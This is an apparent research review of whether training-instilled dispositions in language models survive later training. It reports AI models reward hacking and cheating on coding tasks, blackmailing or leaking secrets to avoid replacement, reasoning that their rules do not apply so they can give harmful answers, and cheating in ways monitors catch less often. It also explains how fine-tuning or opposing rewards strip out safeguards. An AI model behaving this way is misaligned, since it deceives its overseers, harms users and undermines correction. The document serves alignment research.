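Reinforcement learning failed because the models cheated too consistently. GRPO generates several answers to each question and scores each answer against the others:

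advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If all eight answers cheat, they all earn the same reward. Every difference from the average is zero, so the model has nothing to learn from.

Direct preference optimization has a different weakness, because it rewards widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers relative to the starting model. If the probability of the preferred answer rises from one in a trillion to one in a million, the answer is a million times more likely, but the model will still almost never give it.

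These results make supervised fine-tuning look more effective than it would be for a developer who doesn't know the triggers, because the researchers knew them and could train on them directly. Pirate training, which never included the trigger, only suppressed the behaviour.

In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues tested how long the removal of a behaviour lasts. Their method, PEARL, changes GRPO by starting some attempts partway through an answer that already shows the unwanted behaviour, so that the model practises recovering. This resembles the recovery training that Qi and colleagues used for refusals, and it gives GRPO more varied attempts to compare.

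On gpt-oss-20b, the cheating rate after clean-up was 6.0% with supervised fine-tuning, 6.3% with GRPO and 1.7% with PEARL. After training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rates rose to 11.5%, 12.7% and 3.8%. PEARL's clean-up also lasted longest on this model when He et al. deliberately retrained it to cheat, but on Qwen3-4B supervised fine-tuning held up better against larger amounts of cheating data.

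In the five-method comparison, by contrast, harmless supervised training afterwards made models cheat less. In both cases, the models may have been drifting back towards how they behaved before the planting. The cleaned gpt-oss-20b models cheated less than the original's 26.1% and moved up towards that rate. Most models in the five-method comparison still cheated more than the originals, and their rates fell.

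### Whether on-policy training lasts longer

Researchers discussing the 15 planted behaviours suggested that on-policy training might make a behaviour more durable. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers its current version has just produced, rather than from a fixed set of examples. Earlier studies found that on-policy training damages older skills less and teaches behaviours that carry over better to new situations. Neither finding shows that the new behaviour will survive later training, and nobody in the discussion had tested whether it does.

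The evidence is mixed. When He and colleagues removed cheating from gpt-oss-20b with GRPO, which is on-policy, it returned about as fast as when they used supervised fine-tuning. PEARL's results were more durable, although it adds starting points that the current model would not reach by itself.

Sheikh's results suggest that a text's origin matters less than how many times the model is trained on it. Repeated training on its own solutions left the model fragile, while training once on a stronger model's solutions did no harm. But all of these solutions came from fixed sets, so the experiment didn't test on-policy training. De la Fuente and Conmy found that explanations written by another model taught a trait more strongly than the model's own, but also lowered its science score more. They didn't compare how long the trait lasted in each case.

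A direct test would be to teach two models the same behaviour to the same strength, one with on-policy training and the other with fixed examples, and then give both the same later training.

### When durability is unwanted

These methods can preserve bad behaviour as well as good. Training all the weights may help a model remain honest, but it may also help preserve a habit of flattering users that the developer failed to notice. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used TAR, a method designed to protect safeguards, to make a model keep hiding software flaws even after harmless fine-tuning.

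Developers also correct their own models with further training, so anything that protects a disposition from customers' fine-tuning can protect it from the developer too. For example, if a model refuses too many medical questions, the developer may need more data to fix it and may do more damage to its other abilities. LoRA needs less memory than full fine-tuning but may be too weak to correct the fault, and reinforcement learning may fail because the model produces no good answers to reward. Developers therefore have reason to look for faults before they make a model's dispositions durable.

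## Training on documents about how AI systems behave

Instead of training a model on example conversations that show the desired behaviour, a developer can train it on ordinary documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and stories, that describe how AI systems behave. Lu and colleagues found that documents of roughly this kind did not reliably protect refusals. Most other researchers have used them to teach different dispositions, such as honesty or a willingness to be shut down, and their results conflict on how well those dispositions survive later training.

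### How a description can become a disposition

When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", a model that has had only pretraining continues the text as it expects such text to go on. Its expectations come from what it has read about AI, including science fiction and warnings about dangerous machines. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call the resulting mixture of good and bad behaviour the model's alignment prior. One simplified way to picture it is as an average over the characters c that the model might take an AI assistant to be:

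P(bad action) = Σ_c P(c) · P(bad action | c)

Suppose a model can play only two characters, one that always behaves well and one that behaves badly 80% of the time. If the model gives them equal weight, it behaves badly 40% of the time. Documents that reduce the bad character's weight to 10% would cut that rate to 8%, even if the documents contain no example conversations.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this picture. In a fictional scenario where it could sabotage research, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name. Safety training seems to have attached good behaviour partly to the Claude character, and to have changed the model's expectations about other AIs less.

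### Pretraining on good and bad examples

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights, closely following the *Deep Ignorance* recipe. They tested the models on 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a high-stakes situation and offer it two actions. The worse action would help the AI gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its goals.

For each of 2,671 of these questions, language models wrote thousands of documents about AIs facing similar choices. The AI chooses well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and both sets explain its reasons. When the team mixed the documents in from the start of training, they made up about 1% of the text. Another model was trained without them, on data filtered to remove most text about AI. All the models then received the same post-training, which included safety examples. The table shows how often they chose the worse action on the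 questions with matching documents.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Most of it removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Good documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good documents at the very end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
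| Bad documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Bad documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |

("At the very end" means in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining, half of them from the good documents.)

Adding good documents worked much better than removing text about AI. On the 1,503 questions without matching documents, good documents throughout training reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%, so the model had not just memorized answers. But this was a fairly easy test of whether the disposition generalizes, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format. Retellings of classic novels with a kindly AI companion added helped much less than documents about high-stakes choices.

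Documents about AI systems behaving well changed the model more before post-training when they came later in training, but these later effects also faded more during post-training. After post-training, and without a special prompt, the model that saw the documents only in midtraining scored 10.7 points better than the model trained on ordinary web text, while the model that saw them throughout scored 21.7 points better. This is consistent with a benefit from early exposure, although the model that saw them only at the end did almost as well as the one that saw them throughout. The model that saw them throughout also saw about eleven times as many, so timing is not the only difference.

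Surprisingly, training on documents about AI misbehaviour throughout pretraining produced a finished model that behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, and Maini and colleagues proposed something similar about harmful text. But this explanation is incomplete, because using the documents only in midtraining made the finished model behave worse.

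### Harmless and harmful fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code to see whether they would return to their pretraining tendencies. If elasticity applied, the model trained on ordinary web text should have moved from about 35% bad choices back towards 45%. It did not, and the models generally kept the rates they had after post-training.

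This result is encouraging, but the new data was a weak test of the disposition. None of it concerned how an AI should behave, and the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions, which came from the midtraining data. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, found elasticity using data that directly opposed what the model had learned.

But when the team fine-tuned four of the models with LoRA on subtly bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, all four developed emergent misalignment. No kind of pretraining consistently reduced it. After training on risky financial advice, the model with good documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

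*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports another failed attempt to prevent emergent misalignment, in this case the kind caused by reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task to earn a reward instead of doing what the developer wanted. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The documents were meant to keep a model that later learned to cheat from concluding that it was bad in general.

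### The same documents in a reasoning model

The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were too weak for realistic tests of long tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested documents from the same collection on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. After pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 good documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of bad documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

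On the two-option questions, the copy trained on good documents chose well most often and the copy trained on bad documents least often, as expected. All three copies chose well much more often than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller.

The order did not hold across seven chat tests, which covered topics including deception, harmful advice and sabotage of oversight. The copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same on five of the tests. The first did better in a blackmail scenario, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither, so training on documents about AI misbehaviour may have helped regardless of how the stories ended.

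In the last group of tests, the models worked as agents, taking a series of actions to complete a task. Some tests gave them a chance to break rules secretly, and others gave them coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The three copies' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

### Why the results differ

The two studies had largely similar results on the test they both ran. Tice and colleagues did not run the chat and agent tests, so their models might have shown no benefit on those either. Several other differences could still explain why the effect faded in the larger model.

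Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because documents about good behaviour reduced blackmail in a model with 120 billion weights, as described below. The number of tokens doesn't explain much either. The 6.9-billion-weight model that was given good documents at the very end trained on about 500 million tokens of them, while the larger model trained on 340 million at a similar stage. But the larger model had probably trained on far more text in pretraining, so the documents may have been a much smaller share of its training data.

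Post-training is a more promising explanation. Unlike the earlier study, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, and scores on nearly every chat test rose during it regardless of which documents the model had been trained on. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. If documents mainly influence what a model learns from later examples of good behaviour, leaving out those examples would have removed much of the documents' benefit. Repeating the experiment with and without safety examples in post-training would test this.

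### Documents about a model's own principles

There is good evidence that training on documents can influence what a model learns from later examples. Some developers publish a specification or constitution that sets out how their models should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing such a specification before fine-tuning them on examples of the specified behaviour.

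In one demonstration, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were first trained on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed them to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same examples, which only expressed the cheese preferences. Afterward, the first copy expressed preferences for cheaper art and transport, and the second expressed more pro-American political positions.

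A later experiment tested the method on a more serious problem. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The specification explained why fear of being replaced can distort judgement. Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without midtraining, on examples with written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

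Explaining the reasons for rules also made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time when it had learned a bare list of rules, 12% with more detailed rules, and 2% when the specification gave the reasons behind them.

The later training in these experiments taught the same principles as the documents, so it could only reinforce them. Even then, after fine-tuning on 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without midtraining as with it. Both versions were so close to zero, however, that the test could hardly have shown a difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage from midtraining might not last through large amounts of reasoning training.

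Kutasov and colleagues combined documents about Claude's constitution with stories about AIs behaving admirably. The best mixture reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in a test that neither the documents nor the stories mentioned. Kutasov's stories seem to have worked better than those in *Alignment Pretraining*, perhaps because they narrated the character's reasoning as well as its actions.

Demonstrations alone had surprisingly little effect in these experiments. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of a model resisting temptations much like those in the test reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the responses in the transcripts also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

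To test persistence, researchers trained three of four versions of a small Claude model on the constitutional documents, then trained all four for harmlessness with reinforcement learning. The three versions kept their advantage over the fourth throughout. But harmlessness training rewards the behaviour that the documents describe, and the fourth version improved too. The experiment shows that the effects of the documents and later safety training can add together, but it doesn't show that the documents' effect resists unrelated or hostile training. Anthropic has used these document-training methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

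Another 2026 experiment, on constitutional midtraining, compared four versions of Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion weights) trained on documents based on Anthropic's constitution with a control version trained only on general text. All five then went through supervised fine-tuning, followed by unrelated training on school mathematics. After midtraining, the four constitutional versions blackmailed at a rate averaging 18.5 percentage points below the control's. The gap was 18.7 points after supervised fine-tuning and 17.5 after the mathematics, so about 95% of the original difference remained.

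Supervised fine-tuning made all five versions blackmail more, but the documents preserved a difference between them. Right after midtraining, the constitutional versions also did better when a user pressed them to give way, when two values conflicted, and when a prompt suggested that nobody was watching. None of these advantages lasted through supervised fine-tuning. The documents may therefore have had a more lasting effect on the model's default behaviour than on its behaviour under pressure. No version received the same material as fine-tuning examples, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted because the material was presented as documents.

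### When the effect washes out

Documents lost nearly all their advantage in a smaller study of a less familiar disposition, compassion for animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose this disposition because developers rarely train for it, so other safety data would not obscure the result. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents presenting concern for animals as a normal part of good decisions, and another on a similar number of compassionate answers to questions. They then trained both copies on general instructions unrelated to animals. The table gives both models' scores on a test of moral reasoning about animals.

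| Unrelated examples seen afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' lead shrank from 36.4 points to 6.2 and then to 0.5, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Both scores rose in the last step, probably because general instruction training makes a model better at answering such questions. The 52.2% therefore does not measure how much compassion survived. The original comparison was also uneven, since the documents supplied 5.12 million tokens to learn from and the answers only 0.19 million.

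In a separate comparison, however, models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion for humans than models trained on documents about urban density, and this difference was still significant after later instruction training.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* because they added documents to a model that had already had instruction training. This can't be the full explanation, because instruction training also sharply reduced compassion when they started from a base model. Another possible cause is that they used LoRA, which also made the 15 planted behaviours less durable. Tice and colleagues trained all the weights, on a thousand times as many tokens of documents.

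### A few contrary examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how AI systems behave, then tested what happens when a little of the later training data contradicts those documents. The documents describe an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. In one set, the dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules, and in another they choose the cheapest crew. The team trained all of the roughly 110 billion weights of the main model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens.

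They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives led to different choices. In a second version of the fine-tuning data, 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the motive that the model had not read about.

| Fine-tuning data | Charter documents: follows the charter | Profit documents: chooses the cheapest crew |
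|---|---|---|
| Both motives fit every example | 90% | 92% |
| 2% favour the other motive | 13% | 46% |

The 164 examples contained at most 80,000 tokens, so the documents outweighed them by more than 2,000 to 1. A rough calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose the model is weighing up which motive explains its training data:

odds after fine-tuning = odds before × (how well charter explains each example / how well profit does), multiplied over all examples

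An example that fits both motives equally well doesn't change the odds between them, while one that fits profit ten times better divides the odds in favour of the charter by ten. If the documents leave those odds at 1,000 to 1, three such contrary examples make them even. The 164 examples were 2% of the fine-tuning data, but they were the only data that distinguished the two motives. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly. If it did, the model trained on documents about profit would not still have chosen the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

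The contrary examples changed the model's behavior, but when Baines and colleagues asked about the charter in conversation, the model described and endorsed it about as often as before. A developer who checked the model's values by asking about them would have missed the change.

Documents were also a weak substitute for examples when nothing contradicted the documents. The charter had seven rules, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples covered only five. Training on documents about the other two raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed them from 19% to 53%, and raised a smaller model's rate from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone applying them. In a second setting, which used an invented version of Python, models followed the rules missing from the examples less and less as fine-tuning went on.

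Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. Training on the charter documents raised charter-following in one model by 34 percentage points with supervised examples, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task. When the model could reason before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. This resembles the fading that OpenAI saw after reasoning training. The effect may have survived reinforcement learning for Kutasov and colleagues because their rewards favoured the documents' principles, whereas a model could earn the rewards for dispatching crews just as easily by seeking profit.

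Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and they expect leading developers to have better methods than the published ones in their study. Choosing the cheapest crew is also a simpler rule than the charter, which may be why the model trained on documents about the charter changed more. Even so, an ordinary post-training dataset could contain 2% contrary examples by accident, for instance if some coding tasks reward cutting corners, and someone trying to remove the disposition could make every example contrary.

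## Rewarding traits and training character

Baines and colleagues trained dispatcher models on documents about a fair charter, but this had little effect once 2% of the later examples favoured something else. A developer might do better by training something broader than a set of rules, such as honesty. Honesty affects how a model answers questions about medicine, code and its own mistakes, so later training that undermines it in one area might leave it intact in the others. Two studies from 2026 bear on whether broad traits last longer. One rewarded a model for showing good traits and then fine-tuned it on bad advice. The other taught a model a written constitution and then rewarded it for breaking the rules.

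### A small share of trait data

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI with 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote conversations that challenged these traits in 12 fields, each with its own grading criteria. In one conversation, a user wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots within the hour, just to make their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good answer finds a safer way or limits the update to a few robots.

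These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's ordinary mixture. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the ordinary mixture alone. The trait model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, on subjects such as deception, cheating on tasks and health advice. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant.

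The traits also spread across subjects. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. These gains depended on rewarding the traits. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven.

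The trait model refused more often than the comparison model, in 23.9% versus 13.2% of cases on the alignment evaluations and in 2.7% versus 1.5% of everyday conversations. These refusals explain only part of the gain, because the trait model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations in cases where neither model refused.

OpenAI did not release its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL*. On gpt-oss-20b, they reproduced the improvement on new subjects and alignment tests, and greater resistance to prompts that ask the model to play a harmful character. Two newer models gained much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their synthetic data were not good enough for those models, or the models had less room to improve.

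### Fine-tuning on bad medical advice

OpenAI's team first tested resistance to prompts. Across five health evaluations, telling the models to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Telling them to act as a careful adviser helped both about equally, so the trait model still responded to instructions. *Open Character Training* (2025) similarly reports that when prompts pushed against a model's traits, character-trained models generally kept them better than models given the traits in other ways.

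The team then fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
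| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Trait training reduced the fall in scores by an average of 0.07 on the two tests of health, the subject of the attack, and by an average of 0.26 on the other three tests. This is a better result than Tice and colleagues got from training on documents about well-behaved AIs, which did not consistently reduce emergent misalignment.

However, the model in the middle column had received no reinforcement learning. The trait model had received a great deal, 95% of it on ordinary data, and that training alone might make a model's behaviour harder to change. Jagadeesh and colleagues write in their summary that separating the two effects needs further study. They already had the right comparison, a model trained on the ordinary mixture alone, which they used in the test with prompts. Fine-tuning that model on the same bad advice would show how much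 of the protection comes from the traits.

A later experiment included such a control, though only for prompts. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model rewarded for moral reasoning resisted harmful characters far better than the original model. A model given random rewards, with the same exposure to harmful characters during training, showed no measurable resistance. This suggests that the content of the reward matters, but a model learns nothing useful from random rewards, so they are a poor substitute for OpenAI's ordinary mixture.

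The trait model may also have learned less from the bad advice. The HealthBench result is evidence against this, since both models' scores fell by almost the same amount. But those scores started at only around 0.4 and had little room to fall further, which could have hidden a larger difference between the models.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice works against most of the 15 traits only indirectly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger tested more direct opposition. They gave gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules. Three concerned honesty, avoiding serious harm and never gaming an evaluation. The other two were preferences for certain cheeses and for America, which were easy to measure because the original model did not have them.

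The character training had three stages. The model first trained on documents about the constitution, as in model spec midtraining. It then trained on answers that the original model had written with the constitution in its context. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for answers that another model judged consistent with the constitution.

The training worked unevenly. The models almost always chose the right cheeses and American companies, and they gave fewer harmful answers to disguised requests. They cheated less on short written tasks, but about as often as before on a difficult software test. In simulated office scenarios where an AI could take harmful actions, such as leaking confidential documents, two of the three versions did so more often than the original model (9.6% and 6.5% of the time, against 2.4%).

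Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised in one style and penalized them for answering the same requests when they were asked plainly. The table shows the share of new requests in that style that received a seriously harmful answer. In the last two rows, the reward on all the other prompts came from the judge used earlier to train the models on the constitution.

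| Model and reward | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained models | 60% | 85–91% |
| Original model, constitution rewarded on other prompts | 67% | not tested |
| Character-trained models, constitution rewarded on other prompts | 16–32% | 57–73% |

(The ranges show differences between models, starting points or single runs.)

Character training delayed the harmful behaviour but did not prevent it. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution delayed it further, but by the end the model still gave harmful answers to most requests.

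The delay did not depend on the rule against harm. When the team repeated the character training without that rule, the model gave harmful answers to 58.7% of requests after 60 steps, about the same as the models trained with it. This could mean that training on a constitution makes a model more cautious in general, whatever the rules are.

The delay might also come from how reinforcement learning works, though the team did not test this. As in the attempts to remove planted cheating, the algorithm learns little from a request when all the answers to it are alike. Before this training, the original model already answered about 8% of the disguised requests harmfully, and at that rate ten attempts have a 57% chance of including at least one harmful answer. The model without the harm rule started below 1%, and at a rate of 0.5% the chance is only 5%. A character-trained model would therefore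 produce far fewer harmful answers to reinforce at first, then catch up once some had appeared. But a low starting rate does not protect a model for long, since the team also used a different disguise that never worked on the original model before training, and still raised that model's rate of harmful answers to 96% in 150 steps.

### Reasoning that the rules do not apply

After 120 steps, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers came after a written argument that the rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% of the original model's. One argument was that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon", and another was that the request involved crime but not violence. The original model more often treated the request as an ordinary problem and gave no justification.

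Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion that the model already tends to reach. Some of the difference is expected because character training had taught the models to consider their rules while reasoning, and a model that never mentions a rule has no need to explain why it doesn't apply. The character-trained models described the request as harmful or considered whether to answer it in about 86% of their harmful answers, compared with 24% for the original model. Even among these answers, the character-trained models were more likely to narrow a rule to exclude the request, doing so 72% of the time, compared with 25% for the original model.

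Training had evidently not erased the models' knowledge of their rules, and reminders helped only slightly. The team put the constitution back in the prompt and, separately, started the model's reasoning with a reference to it. Both usually reduced harmful answers, but most of the effect of the opposing rewards remained. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) had found something similar with a constitution that appeared only in the prompt. Asking the models to follow it rigorously improved compliance on average, but in most settings compliance still declined as training continued.

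A monitor that reads this kind of reasoning could flag a model that keeps finding exceptions to its rules, and so alert the developer that a reward is teaching the wrong thing. The monitor would not help against an attacker who is retraining the model.

### Whether reasons for the rules help

The constitution came in three versions. The first included only the rules, the second added the reason that the model must follow them because its constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from loyalty to America. In the third version, for example, the model avoids causing harm because America's lead in AI depends on other countries trusting American systems.

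The reasons made little difference. After the opposing rewards, all three models gave harmful answers about equally often and justified them in much the same way. In one variation, where the constitution's judge scored only the plainly worded requests, the model with assigned rules gave harmful answers to 25–31% of disguised requests, compared with 45–65% for the other two. That advantage did not appear in other settings.

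Li and colleagues found that explaining a rule made a model much less likely to reinterpret it, but their experiment didn't reward the model for reinterpreting it. A reason may help a model decide an unclear case but have little effect when a reward consistently favours one answer. National advantage is also an odd reason to refuse to help someone hurt people, and a more natural reason might have worked better. Khursheed and colleagues trained each version only once, so they could easily have missed a small difference.

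### What survived

In a second experiment, which left out the version with bare rules, the team rewarded the models for passing coding tasks, which they could do by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible programming problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. Devoting about a quarter of the training to questions about the constitution did not help, even though some of those questions were about gaming a metric.

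The cheating also became harder to detect in one of two coding tests. Three monitoring models, each set to wrongly flag 2% of honest work, caught a smaller share of the cheating by the character-trained models than by the original model. This seems to be because the character-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot, rather than because they hid it better.

Outside the rewarded behaviour, more of the character remained:

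- After the coding rewards, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short written tasks.
- After the rewards for harmful answers, the original model lied more often under pressure, while the character-trained models barely changed.
- The cheese preference mostly survived both kinds of training.

The preference for America often weakened, even when the later rewards did not oppose it. Every model took harmful actions more often in the office scenarios after being rewarded for harmful answers, so dispositions sometimes changed even when they were far from the trained behaviour.

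### Comparing the two studies

Both studies found weak protection against what the later training taught and stronger protection for some other behaviours.

| Later training | Behaviour it taught | Other behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on bad medical advice | Health scores fell slightly less | Alignment scores fell much less |
| Rewards for harmful answers in one style | Appeared more slowly, then about equally often | Lying barely rose, but harmful actions in office scenarios did |
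| Rewards for cheating in coding tasks | Models still learned to cheat | Cheating stayed lower on short written tasks |

Much of the result in the first row may come from ordinary reinforcement learning, because the comparison model was unsuitable. Khursheed and colleagues call that model compute-matched when they cite the OpenAI study, but only the study's other tests used a compute-matched model. Their own comparison is cleaner, since the original and character-trained models went through the same opposing training. But they used only one model, with 20 billion parameters, and trained it with LoRA throughout, which made the 15 planted behaviours less durable than full fine-tuning did.

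The pattern helps explain why some earlier results looked better. Kutasov and colleagues followed training on constitutional documents with harmlessness training, which rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described. A 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, cited by Khursheed's team, found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later reinforcement learning for general ability. The later rewards did not favour the opposite behaviour in either case. Developers will not always know when rewards do favour it, because a coding task that can be passed by cheating may look like any other. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, which could help developers find such tasks.

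The type of pressure probably matters too, but we can't tell how much from these studies. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model the bad answers directly, whereas under reinforcement learning the model has to produce some of them first. That difference was decisive when researchers tried to remove planted cheating: supervised training largely removed it, but reinforcement learning mostly did not. An attacker who fine-tuned a character-trained model on examples of harmful compliance might therefore succeed faster than the opposing rewards did. Neither study tried this attack, even though it has removed refusals cheaply since 2023.

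Neither study compared broad traits with narrow rules. OpenAI's health experiment shows that a trait learned in one subject can appear in others, but that doesn't show that the trait lasts. To test whether broad traits last better than narrow rules, a developer could teach one copy of a model general traits and another a list of specific refusals, using the same amount of reinforcement learning, and then fine-tune both on the same harmful examples.

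Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may entrench a model's character more deeply than a few steps of supervised training. They warn that it could entrench a harmful character in the same way.

### Values that fit together

A constitution usually contains many values, and some combinations may hold up better than others. In October 2026 Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested whether models keep to their values more reliably when those values resemble one another. They took their values from Anthropic's constitution. For each one, they recorded a model's internal activity on answers that supported the value and on answers that opposed it, and used the average difference as a vector v. The coherence of a set of n values is the average cosine between all pairs:

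coherence = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i<j} cos(v_i, v_j)

For three values whose pairs have cosines of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the coherence is 0.4.

The team trained 64 copies of Qwen3-8B with direct preference optimization, each on a different set of six values. To test a copy, they gave it a dilemma, planted an opening answer that went against its values, and continued with a neutral message. They measured how often copies that had originally answered in line with their values still did so. Copies trained on more coherent sets did so more often, with a rank correlation of 0.43. When the team calculated coherence from written descriptions of the values instead, the correlation was 0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance, so values with similar descriptions are not necessarily close in the model.

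A correlation of 0.43 leaves most of the variation between sets unexplained, and coherence might not be the cause. If six values are nearly the same, the training examples for each also teach the other five, so the model in effect gets more training on a narrower target. If that explains the correlation, the result would favour narrow training over broad training.

Resisting a planted opening is also much easier than resisting fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues' recovery training stopped nearly all attacks that planted an opening but fewer than half of those that used harmful fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their 64 models further, so it remains unknown whether the more coherent sets would also take longer to train away.
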